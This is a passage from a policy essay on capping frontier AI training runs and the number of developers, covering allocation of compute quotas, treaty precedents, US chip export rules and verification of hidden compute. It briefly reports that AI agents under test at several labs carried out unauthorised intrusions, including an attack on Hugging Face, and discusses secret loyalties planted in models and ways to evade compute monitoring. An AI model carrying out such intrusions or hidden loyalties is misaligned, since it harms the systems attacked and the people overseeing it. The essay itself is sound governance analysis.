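A per-run cap also differs from Gan's common rule, which limits the share of compute that each laboratory uses for research. The best share in the main version is only 0.06 per cent. Under a per-run cap, a laboratory could use half its compute for research if it divided the work into small enough runs. The fall from 75 to 6 per cent therefore shows the value of stopping a race, but it does not show what a per-run cap would achieve.

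Even if the race ended, each laboratory could still fail on its own. If the remaining 6 per cent risk came from independent failures at three laboratories, each would have a risk of about 2 per cent. Twenty laboratories working at the same slow pace would have a combined risk of about 33 per cent. Limiting the number of developers could therefore be useful even when nobody was racing, unless most failures came from flaws that all the laboratories shared.

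A low cap also allows more organisations to train near it, as the chip prices show. Suppose a cap increases the number of developers from ten to forty but cuts each one's yearly risk of causing a disaster from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent. If failures are independent, the yearly chance of at least one disaster falls from 18 per cent to 7.7 per cent. Limiting the field to ten again would lower it to 2 per cent. In this example the cap reduces the risk more than the limit on developers does, though the limit removes most of what remains. If the cap only halved each developer's risk, however, the chance of a disaster would rise to 33 per cent, and limiting the number of developers would matter much more.

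### The danger of too much power in too few hands

These calculations leave out the danger that somebody uses AI to take power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that small groups could do this more easily than in the past. A coup normally needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse to take part. If AI systems can do their work, the plotters no longer need their cooperation.

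A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. A developer's leaders could build a secret loyalty into models that the government or army later uses. A small group could also keep the most capable models for itself and use them to plan a coup, develop weapons or hack its opponents.

Having fewer developers makes it easier for one group to control all the best models. It would also make a model's secret loyalty more dangerous, because more ministries would depend on the same model. The number of developers matters less if a head of government openly demands loyal systems, since five companies in one country may all have to obey the same president. Having developers in several countries would protect better than having several in one. Barnett and Scher say a US national project would have to avoid authoritarian power grabs, among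 other failures, and they rate the risk of permanent bad rule as medium even under the worldwide halt they favour.

A single project also removes outside checks. An employee who objects to a decision can't join a competitor, customers can't compare its models with anyone else's, and outside researchers may have nowhere else to get enough computing power to test its claims. This is partly why Plan A encourages many companies to reach the frontier. Belfield disagrees that centralisation must increase misuse. He thinks a project shared by several democracies could be more legitimate and harder to misuse than one run by a large company or a single state.

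Having fewer developers can also make each failure more widespread. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, warn that if banks and hospitals depend on a small number of systems, a flaw in one could disrupt many of them at once. If five developers share the market equally, a flaw in one affects a fifth of users. With twenty developers, each flaw affects a twentieth of users, but flaws occur four times as often, so the average number of people affected is the same. Having more developers therefore helps mainly when one large failure is worse than several small ones, as it would be if every hospital in a city stopped working on the same day.

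But more companies don't guarantee more variety. Choi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that most leading language systems were adaptations of a few underlying models. In their own model of two firms, similar technology also makes a premature launch more likely. A firm that expects its own product to be safe can expect its rival's to be safe too, so it has more reason to launch first and win customers. If testing before launch is poor, each firm may instead wait for the other to launch and reveal whether the technology is safe.

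In another Forethought analysis, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson compared one Western AGI project with several. A single project would end the race between Western companies, but it might alarm China and intensify the race between countries. It could have better security, but it would also be a more attractive target. They found the overall effect on racing and security unclear and the effect on concentration of power clearly bad, and they tentatively concluded that merging the projects would be a mistake. Forethought's later plan for an international project tries to reduce the danger of concentrated power by giving allies a veto over the most important decisions.

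*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) treats concentrated power as a danger in itself and competitive pressure as something that makes other dangers worse. Having fewer developers concentrates power and may reduce competitive pressure, but nobody has measured either effect well enough to compare them. The earlier table can roughly illustrate the tradeoff. If three-quarters of each developer's risk comes from shared flaws, going from twenty developers to five lowers the yearly risk of a catastrophe by 7 percentage points. Somebody who considers a permanent dictatorship as bad as a catastrophe should then reject the limit if it raises the yearly risk of such a dictatorship by more than 7 points.

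### What happened in 2026

Agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face in July. Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also carried out unauthorised intrusions in 2026. A government issuing five licences would almost certainly have given one to each of these four companies, so a numerical limit would not have prevented the incidents by excluding the developers responsible. The intrusions also show that money, experience and large safety teams don't make a developer's p negligible.

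These incidents don't show that large companies are more dangerous than small ones. Large companies run more tests on more capable models, and they may be better at noticing when something goes wrong. A smaller developer might have had a similar incident without discovering or reporting it. If the world has ten to twenty frontier developers, the four with known incidents make up 20 to 40 per cent of them, but this is only the known minimum for one year. Nobody can work out the probability of a catastrophe from these incidents, because none of them was catastrophic.

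It is also unclear whether the four companies' failures were independent. If they resulted from similar training methods or testing mistakes, they are evidence for the lower rows of the first table, where reducing the number of developers achieves little. If each company made a different mistake, the failures support the top row. Four companies are too few to settle this, even with full technical reports on every incident.

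Events in September are some evidence that a small group can agree quickly. When Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists also signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow AI development.

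On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's call, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It also doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, so Gan expects it won't slow the race.

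The speed of the agreement may have had little to do with the number of companies. All of them are American, the president took part, and the July attack had given them an urgent reason to act. No Chinese developer signed, although a compute cap would have to bind Chinese companies too. A larger group of sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, also agreed on voluntary commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024. Neither agreement shows whether companies would accept a binding limit on training, which would burden them far more than an audit would.

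## How licences and compute quotas could be shared out

If a treaty fixed the number of developers or the total compute they may use, governments would have to agree on how to share out either licences or quotas of FLOP. States and firms would usually learn the rules before they took effect, so every rule would also change their behaviour in the meantime.

### Shares by past compute, power, population or statehood

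Grandfathering gives licences to developers that already train near the ceiling. This is probably the easiest rule to negotiate, because American and Chinese firms would gain the most and a treaty most needs their governments' agreement. But if diplomats announce that any developer that completes a run of 10^25 FLOP before 2028 will keep a licence, every firm that can get 2,500 H100s will have a reason to finish such a run in time, perhaps by skipping safety tests. A company could also split in two and claim two licences.

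Setting the cut-off date in the past prevents developers from rushing to qualify. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did this by limiting nuclear-weapon status to states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. But under a past date, a developer that had paused for safety reasons could have a weaker claim than one that had carried on.

The major powers could instead negotiate a fixed ratio, such as two Chinese training runs for every three American ones. This would favour the states with the most bargaining power. Before the talks, each power would have a reason to build data centres that it could offer to give up, and afterwards each would look for activities that the ratio didn't count.

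The United States already applies a ratio to some chip exports. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* in the Federal Register, replacing a presumption against licences for China with case-by-case review. Under the revised policy, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of shipments to American customers. A manufacturer can therefore sell more to China by selling more to American customers. The ratio also does not account for the chips that each country already has.

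Sharing by population would favour India and China, which each have about 17 or 18 per cent of the world's people. It would give nobody a reason to buy chips before the cut-off date, and no government could increase its population quickly enough to matter. Governments could still exaggerate their populations or argue over old data, such as India's, which last completed a census in 2011. Many populous countries also have few AI chips, so they would own rights they couldn't use themselves.

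Equal shares per state would favour small countries. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would get as much as India. Developers would look for governments willing to host them in name only, just as shipowners register vessels in Panama or Liberia. States could also gain by acting together while staying legally separate, as the European Union's members would have 27 shares between them while the United States would have one.

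### Dividing a budget of 10^27 FLOP

Suppose the treaty allows 10^27 FLOP of large training runs a year worldwide, with a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP per run. That is enough for 100 runs at the ceiling. The table shows three ways to divide this budget, using the shares of AI computing capacity that Abecassis and colleagues report, a world population of 8.2 billion, and the 193 members of the United Nations. The numbers in brackets show how many complete runs at the ceiling each group could do if its members combined their shares.

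| | By present compute | By population | Equally per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7.5 × 10^26 (75) | 4.1 × 10^25 (4) | 5.2 × 10^24 (0) |
| China | 1.5 × 10^26 (15) | 1.7 × 10^26 (17) | 5.2 × 10^24 (0) |
| European Union | 5 × 10^25 (5) | 5.5 × 10^25 (5) | 1.4 × 10^26 (13) |
| All other states | 5 × 10^25 (5) | 7.3 × 10^26 (73) | 8.5 × 10^26 (84) |

A holder can complete a run at the per-run cap, C, only if its share of the total budget, T, is at least C/T, which here is 1 per cent. If quotas are allocated by population, a country needs 82 million people to get one such run a year. Only about 19 countries have that many, and Britain, France and South Korea are not among them. If every state gets an equal share, none can complete a run at the cap alone, but any two can by pooling their quotas.

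A higher ceiling on each run makes the problem worse. At 10^24 FLOP, even equal shares would give each state five full-sized runs a year. At 10^26, the whole world could carry out only ten. If the budget were divided according to present compute, the United States could do seven of these and China one, while the European Union would have enough for half of one. If it were divided by population, only India and China could do one alone. With equal shares, twenty states would have to pool their compute for a single run. At 10^27, the entire budget would cover only one run, so every state would have to contribute its whole share.

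A share of 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP is still useful, since it slightly exceeds Scher and colleagues' estimate of the training compute for DeepSeek-R1. But a model trained with it would compete with models trained on twice as much compute. Many governments would therefore do better to pool or sell their shares. They could also save unused quota from one year to the next, if the treaty allowed it.

Much depends on the size of the budget. By the earlier estimate, the world's chips could in theory complete 25,000 runs of 10^25 FLOP a year, so this budget of 10^27 FLOP would use 0.4 per cent of that capacity. Doubling it to 2 × 10^27 FLOP would give every state one full run under equal shares, but would also allow up to 200 runs worldwide.

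### Auctions, lotteries and safety tests

A regulator could also choose among developers directly, for example by auction. An auction favours whoever has the most money, although the public collects the monopoly rent. Firms would prepare by raising capital or merging. Bidders might secretly agree to keep prices low, or a rich firm might buy a second licence through another company and leave it unused. Britain dealt with part of this problem in 2000, when it auctioned five third-generation mobile licences and reserved one for a newcomer.

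A lottery favours neither rich firms nor established ones, but it rewards people for applying as many times as possible. When the US government used lotteries for mobile phone licences in the 1980s, speculators sent in hundreds of thousands of applications, and many winners sold their licences to telephone companies. An AI regulator could avoid most of this by giving one ticket to each developer that passed a safety test and forbidding the resale of licences. Large companies would still fight the idea, because an established developer might lose its place by chance after spending billions of dollars.

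Awarding licences on merit is the only rule here that directly rewards safety work before the cut-off date. Large companies would have an advantage because they can afford bigger safety teams. With a fixed number of licences, the regulator would have to rank developers, not just check that each one met a standard. If the ranking penalised recorded accidents, developers could improve their positions by doing less to detect them. They could also train models to do well on the safety tests without making them safer in other situations.

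Finke describes a similar problem with conditions for relaxing a compute cap. Companies with money at stake would work hard to meet a condition whatever its purpose, and conditions that closely track the real risk are generally hard to verify. A safety ranking would be even more contentious, because a state whose developer came sixth could blame the judges.

A graduation rule lets late entrants qualify by meeting published conditions, such as accepting inspections and securing their data centres, so it rewards compliance rather than racing to beat a deadline. A country might stop meeting the conditions once admitted, so inspectors would have to keep checking. Existing members could also make the conditions harder whenever an applicant was close to meeting them.

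Existing developers would have a strong reason to keep out new ones if the total compute budget was fixed. If five developers share 10^27 FLOP equally, each gets 2 × 10^26. Admitting a sixth cuts each share to about 1.7 × 10^26. A treaty could set aside, say, 20 per cent of the budget for late entrants from the start, so that a new developer would take nothing from the others.

### Battleships in a ratio of 5:5:3

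The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 worked much like a per-run cap combined with quotas. No new capital ship (a battleship or battlecruiser) could displace more than 35,000 tons, and each navy also had a limit on its total tonnage:

| | Capital-ship tonnage | Ratio | Ships of the maximum size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 | 15 |
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 15 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 9 |
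| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 5 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 5 |

The American negotiators based their proposal on existing fleets, which led to a dispute over which ships counted as existing. Japan insisted that its new battleship *Mutsu* was finished and should not be scrapped. The other powers gave way, and in return the United States kept two more of its newest ships and Britain built two.

Japanese admirals wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage, which they considered the minimum for defending their home waters. Their government accepted 60 per cent after Britain and the United States agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands.

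The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many could be built, and the navies soon began building cruisers of exactly that size. Britain, the United States and Japan closed this gap with a second treaty in 1930. It allowed Japan about 60 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers and about 70 per cent in smaller warships overall. Many Japanese officers thought these ratios were dangerous and humiliating.

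In 1934 Japan demanded the same upper limit for every navy, and Britain and the United States refused. That December Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which ended two years later. Japan then laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice the treaty's maximum size. Japan left partly because of its smaller quota, but it had also invaded Manchuria in 1931 and by 1934 wanted a navy for expansion, so a somewhat larger quota might not have kept it in the treaty. Still, the treaty gave Japan no way to raise its share from 3 to the 5 that Britain and the United States each had.

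The two years' notice gave the other navies time to prepare. Finke recommends only four months for an AI agreement, because a state outside it might build a frontier data centre that quickly and the members would need to respond. A short notice period helps members respond to an outsider in time, but it gives them less time to prepare when another member leaves.

### A delay and a fund for developing countries

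The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). It required industrial countries to cut from their 1986 levels. Because 1986 was already over, nobody could get a larger quota by making more CFCs.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay each step by ten years. For the main CFCs, their later limits were based on the lower of their average use from 1995 to 1997 and 0.3 kilograms per person. This gave some of them a reason to use more in those years, but the per-person limit kept the possible gain small.

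India and China at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol because they expected replacing CFCs to be expensive. In 1990 the members created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, and gave rich and poor countries seven seats each on its committee. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

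Both treaties treated countries unequally, but the Montreal Protocol set a date for the inequality to end. Industrial countries, which had the most to lose, had to stop almost all CFC production by 1996, and developing countries had until 2010. Members also kept adding chemicals to the list, including some CFC substitutes, so manufacturers couldn't escape the limits for long by switching to another harmful gas.

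The Montreal Protocol addressed an easier problem than an AI treaty would. Companies found affordable substitutes for CFCs, and the quotas mattered less as every country's use fell towards zero. A quota for frontier training, by contrast, could become more valuable every year. The protocol also let poor countries delay their cuts, whereas a delay under a compute cap would make them wait for permission to do more. The closest AI equivalent is probably a guaranteed date on which a late entrant's share begins to grow, with funding for computing until then.

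### The American tiers of 2025

The Biden administration issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in January 2025. It capped exports of AI chips, not training runs, but it came closer to a worldwide system of compute quotas than anything governments had tried before. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* compares the policy's three tiers to "First-Class, Coach, and No Ticket". Eighteen close allies and partners could buy unlimited chips, most other countries had a limit, and countries such as China could not buy advanced chips at all.

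Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) gives the limit in the unit that the rule used, total processing performance (TPP). Each capped country, "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia", could import 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists several ways to get more:

| Buyer | Limit, in advanced GPUs |
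|---|---|
| Anyone placing a small order | About 1,700, without a licence and outside the country's cap |
| Ordinary buyers in a capped country | 50,000 between them |
| The same, if their government signs a security agreement with the United States | 100,000 between them |
| An approved "national" company, based anywhere except a country of concern | 320,000 over two years |
| An approved "universal" company, based in a close ally or partner | 7% of its worldwide capacity in any one capped country |

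Approved companies had to meet strict security standards. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and no more than a quarter outside the top tier, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The fact sheet listed no conditions for joining the 18 countries.

Companies therefore had a much clearer way than countries to raise their chip allowances. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explained that chips for an approved company would not count against the country's cap. One approved company could have obtained more than six times as many chips as all the ordinary buyers in its country combined. This gave companies a good reason to improve their security but made the national cap a poor guide to how much compute a country would have.

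The limits also allowed larger training runs than most proposed ceilings would. At 40 per cent utilisation, 50,000 H100s can complete a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 116 days. In less than three weeks, even 1,700 H100s, which needed no licence, could exceed the 10^24 FLOP ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose.

Allies subject to the caps objected. The rule had put 17 of the European Union's 27 members, including Poland, in the second tier, and the European Commission expressed concern the day it was announced. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) warned that the caps had shown other countries that the United States was willing to control their access to compute, and that even close allies were calling for alternatives to American suppliers. Another Carnegie Endowment article (2025) describes the rule as a compromise between keeping chips from rivals, promoting American technology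 and gaining leverage over undecided countries.

The Trump administration withdrew the framework on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The quotas were therefore never properly tested. Because the US government had written them alone, a new president could drop them without consulting any of the countries they covered.

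The administration first replaced the tiers with individual deals. Egan reports a plan to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced chips a year, ten times what ordinary buyers in a capped country could have imported over three years. The early approvals were much smaller. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) reports that in November 2025 the United States authorised the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newer design, for two companies in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. The Emirates had also promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years.

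A leaked draft from early 2026 would have made this kind of bargain a general rule. It set tiers by the size of the order instead of by country. It offered a simplified procedure for orders of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and required prior approval for larger ones. For orders of more than 200,000 chips, it also required the host government to give security guarantees and the buyer to invest in American AI. The government withdrew the draft in March 2026 after criticism from industry and disagreements inside the White House.

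A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 contains no national quotas. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it formally repealed the 2025 framework and required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for certain American-owned or preapproved buyers. Exporters also need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

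A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary may put more countries on the list. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) expects major effects on several industries, and companies can comment until January 2027. The government can now respond to smuggling without rewriting every country's quota. But in 2025 a capped country could see its limit and the conditions for doubling it, whereas Malaysia has no stated limit to plan around.

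### Whether holders may sell their shares

If a treaty forbade quota sales, much of the example budget would go unused, because many holders could not complete a full training run or had no developer. If it allowed sales, those holders would get some money for their shares. At an illustrative price of $10 million per 10^24 FLOP, dividing the world budget equally would give each state a share worth $52 million a year, while dividing it by population would give India a share worth nearly $1.8 billion a year.

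But the richest developers could buy almost all the shares. An allocation that began with 193 equal shares might end with two or three companies holding all 100 runs. Sales could also undo a bargain between the major powers. If the United States and China had agreed on a ratio between their shares, neither would want the other to buy more from third countries.

The treaty could limit how much anyone may hold. If developers use the whole budget T, and each must hold at least *a* and at most *b*, then the number of developers N satisfies

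T/b ≤ N ≤ T/a

If the total budget were 10^27 FLOP and each developer received between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26, there would be between ten and twenty developers. Inspectors would have to treat companies under common ownership as one developer. They would also need to look for firms that trained models for others.

The Montreal Protocol let one country transfer part of its production allowance to another, as long as their combined production stayed within their combined limits. An AI treaty could similarly allow one-year leases, so that a government short of money could rent out its share without giving up its successors' right to train.

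Auction revenue could also pay for poorer countries' access to AI. In the example, auctioning a fifth of the world budget would raise $2 billion a year, enough to buy about 64,000 H100s at 2025 prices. They could use these chips to run existing models, which would help many of them more than permission to train a new one. But the fund would earn more when permits were scarce. If the treaty's members later decided that larger budgets were safe, permit prices could fall, and the countries that relied on the fund might oppose the change.

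## Whether the limits could be enforced

A training licence is worth buying only if firms without one cannot train the same model. Inspectors would have to hold licensed developers to the per-run cap and everyone else to a lower limit. Governments would also need a way to punish a powerful state that broke the rules.

Companies' own reports would not be enough, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to look for secret training runs and data centres. A country could use some of these methods on its own, but others require a state to admit inspectors or accept rules about advanced hardware.

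### What counts as one training run

A developer could appear to stay under the cap by leaving some of the computation out of the total. Scher and colleagues therefore count fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any large search for better settings that changes the model, as well as pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns general patterns. Developers can save time by using less precise arithmetic, such as 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. Inspectors would count the operations both as performed and as 16-bit equivalents, and use the higher total.

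The rules also have to cover these cases:

| Kind of work | What the rules must settle |
|---|---|
| Several rounds of post-training | Whether the rounds add up; ten rounds of 10^23 FLOP make 10^24 |
| Reuse of an older model | Whether the new model inherits the older one's total |
| Work at several sites | Who keeps a single total for all of them |
| Work by several firms | Whether the total follows the model or the firm |
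| Training on another model's output | Whether the other model's training counts |

Suppose a developer starts from an old model that took 10^26 FLOP to train. If that compute counts toward the new model's total, the new model is already far above a cap of 10^24 FLOP, and nobody may train it further. Scher and colleagues avoid this by setting a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. That limit applies to each run, so the treaty would also need a rule for adding up the compute used in successive runs.

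Joint training by several firms is a particular problem when the number of licences is fixed. If two firms each spend 6 × 10^23 FLOP on parts of the same model, both are under a cap of 10^24, but training the model has used 1.2 × 10^24. Inspectors would have to add up the compute used for each model across all the firms involved.

Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, a developer planning a training run above 10^22 FLOP would show inspectors its code, its data and an estimate of the total compute. The inspectors could approve small changes in advance, examine the partly trained model and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. They could also repeat some of the declared work to see whether they got the same result. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

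Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be enough for chips that inspectors already supervise, because in the worst case somebody can cut the power to the building. But even with only five licensed developers, inspectors would also have to watch every large data centre that runs models, because any of these centres might be able to train them too.

### Following a chip from the factory

Scher and colleagues would have inspectors follow each new AI chip from one of the few factories that make such chips, through testing, packaging and server assembly, to a registered data centre. Any factory the inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

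Members of the agreement could normally sell chips to each other but not to outsiders. Selling the machines that make chips would require the consent of both the United States and China. A country that left the agreement could use its existing chips for only a few years, but one with its own chip factory could keep making new ones.

Some checks on chip sales already exist. Scott Alexander reports in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten) that US rules from January 2026 make chip companies check who their customers are. The companies must also certify that those customers check who their own customers are and have secure buildings. The Washington think tank IFP recommends that the US government track sales of American chips and prepare verification measures through its AI dialogue with China.

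Every government would have 120 days to register its chip clusters, with locations and serial numbers where available. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction, because someone might otherwise repair them for use in a secret laboratory.

Clusters of up to 16 H100s would need no registration. Chips would count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work on the same task or have fast connections between them. The earlier estimate that 16 H100s need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 40 per cent utilisation. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation, Scher and colleagues estimate that it would take two years. The rest of this section uses their faster rate.

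| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | When authorities should have found all larger clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Each deadline falls at about the time a hidden cluster of that size could finish a forbidden run, so the schedule is tight. The paper predicts that the smallest clusters will take far longer to find than the 120 days governments have to declare them.

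A higher cap would be much easier to enforce. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, a cluster of 1,000 H100s would need 32 years to exceed it, so inspectors could concentrate on very large sites.

### What each method can establish

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into monitoring known chips, stopping new chips from disappearing, and finding chips that are already hidden. They think that inspectors could do the first two even under a low cap, but that finding hidden chips becomes impractical as the clusters get smaller.

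| Method | What it can establish | How well it works now |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Which chips are in a building, and whether they stay there | Usable at once if the state allows access |
| Power and network measurements | Whether the chips' activity matches the declared work | May not cover every case |
| Security features on the chip | Where a chip is and what it may do | Not yet secure against governments |
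| Production tracking | Whether new chips reach registered sites | Feasible while there are few factories |
| Satellite images | Whether a large data centre exists | Reliable above about 10,000 H100s |
| Electricity records | Whether a site draws heavy, steady power | Cannot separate AI from some other industries |
| Sales records, interviews and whistleblowers | Who owns chips, and sometimes where they are | Less useful for small sites, which leave fewer traces |

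*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says inspectors could start counting chips on site immediately. Scher and colleagues expect secure on-chip features to take another two to five years to develop, and then more time to add to old chips or build into new ones.

Cooling equipment is the main sign of a data centre in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. In one test on a sample of satellite images, a computer program detected every data centre above 10 megawatts and none below.

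Nobody was trying to hide those data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Their threshold for satellite detection comes from a single public study, so intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

### Estimates of hidden computing power

In *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to build AI that could rapidly improve itself and give its owner a decisive advantage.

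A secret project might still break a compute cap in much less than a decade. In one branch of the scenario, it has about 500,000 H100 equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. If the project could use its chips together, it could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 23 days, which would break every cap in the main proposals.

The estimate of a decade assumes that progress depends mainly on compute, so a project with this little compute would advance slowly. It also assumes that few new algorithms leak to the project, although Plan A would make companies publish their research.

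Legal developers also keep improving their models under Plan A, so the secret project has to catch up with models that are still getting better. Under the ban that Scher and colleagues propose, legal models would improve very little, so the same hidden chips could give their owner a much larger advantage.

There are several reasons to doubt the 98.5 per cent figure. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips, or 78 per cent, to a company. They think further work would leave about a million, or 5 per cent, unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

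Governments could find hidden chips more effectively than public researchers by demanding sales records, questioning technicians and searching buildings. But the AI Futures Project says in *Additional research for Plan A* that its team members had different intuitions about secret projects and that it remains substantially uncertain. Scher and colleagues write that the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share of the total. If 1.5 per cent of chips were hidden, that would be 300,000 out of 20 million, but 3 million out of 200 million.

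### How long control remains possible

Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. One reason is that algorithmic progress reduces compute needs. Estimates of the yearly reduction range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60.

If a dangerous model needs n chips today and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, the number of years until m chips are enough is

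ln(n/m) / ln(g)

Suppose a dangerous model now needs 100,000 H100s for 117 days, or about 10^27 FLOP.

| Chips that would be enough | If compute needs fall 3-fold a year | If they fall 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000, below which satellites become unreliable | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| 1,000 | 4.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 16, which need no registration | 8 years | 2.1 years |

At the slower rate, which is close to Ho and colleagues' central estimate, a government would have several years to find small clusters and restrict research. At the faster rate, it might have less time than Scher and colleagues allow for registering existing clusters.

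Distributed training, in which chips at separate sites work on one model, would also make small clusters more dangerous. The largest successful decentralised run so far reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a frontier model, according to Astral Codex Ten. But 0.1 per cent of 10^27 FLOP is 10^24 FLOP, enough to reach the strictest ceilings. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unregistered clusters, lowering their permitted size or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. A skilled developer might still disguise the traffic.

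Ordinary computers are a more distant concern, because no government could secretly organise enough of them to train a frontier model. Plan A estimates that training one would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the world's phones and computers.

Talk of a treaty could make control harder, because governments might stockpile chips before the rules took effect. Barnett thinks some of these changes would be almost impossible to reverse. For example, a government can't make researchers forget an algorithm, though it can improve its inspections or change its mind about sanctions. He recommends tracking chips now, since nobody knows when it will be too late. Governments could also use the tracking to enforce much milder rules than a halt.

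### Chips that run models but cannot train them

Governments could relax some of these controls if most chips were good at running models but nearly useless for training large ones. Training can involve thousands of chips that constantly exchange updates, while a few chips can run a copy of the finished model without contacting the others. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the speed of connections between chips, so that data centres could run models for customers but couldn't practically train a large one.

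Chips that can run existing models but lack the fast connections used for frontier training would make a limit on developers easier to accept. A country without a training licence could still own a large data centre and run its own copies of existing models. Inspectors could then concentrate on the smaller number of chips with fast connections.

The restriction would have to resist tampering, and it wouldn't affect unrestricted chips that somebody had already hidden. Better methods of distributed training could also let developers train models over slow connections. Even without that, a developer could use the restricted chips to produce training data or to let a reasoning model work longer on each problem. Barnett warns that the sharp difference between training a model and running it may not last.

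### Open weights and copied answers

An unlicensed firm doesn't need to train a model if it can download one. The weights of the largest open models take up about 1 terabyte, and the 16 H100s that anyone can own without registering them have 1.28 terabytes of memory. Anyone with $500,000 of chips could therefore run such a model without an inspector knowing. If the model turned out to be dangerous, governments couldn't confirm that everyone had deleted it.

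Soon after Plan A appeared in July 2026, Alexander estimated that open models would match Anthropic's Claude Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months if trends continued. Finke's estimate that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones suggests a similar lag, since most leading open models are Chinese. The lag could grow if the companies that publish these models didn't receive licences, but it would disappear as soon as one licensed developer published its best model.

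Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030 but would still require them to publish their methods. Alexander worries that a government might adopt the ban on open weights without the publication requirement, which would give the leading companies more power.

Distillation is harder to prevent. A developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker one on the answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them from DeepSeek-R1, to improve six smaller models.

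This takes little compute. Training requires roughly six operations for each of the model's parameters and each token, a word or part of a word. If 800,000 examples have 5,000 tokens each, one pass through a model with 70 billion parameters takes

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP

Three passes take about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, half the level at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring. Keep the Future Human proposes counting the stronger model's training compute toward the copy's total, which would put the copy over many caps. But inspectors would first have to learn that the copy existed and where its training data came from.

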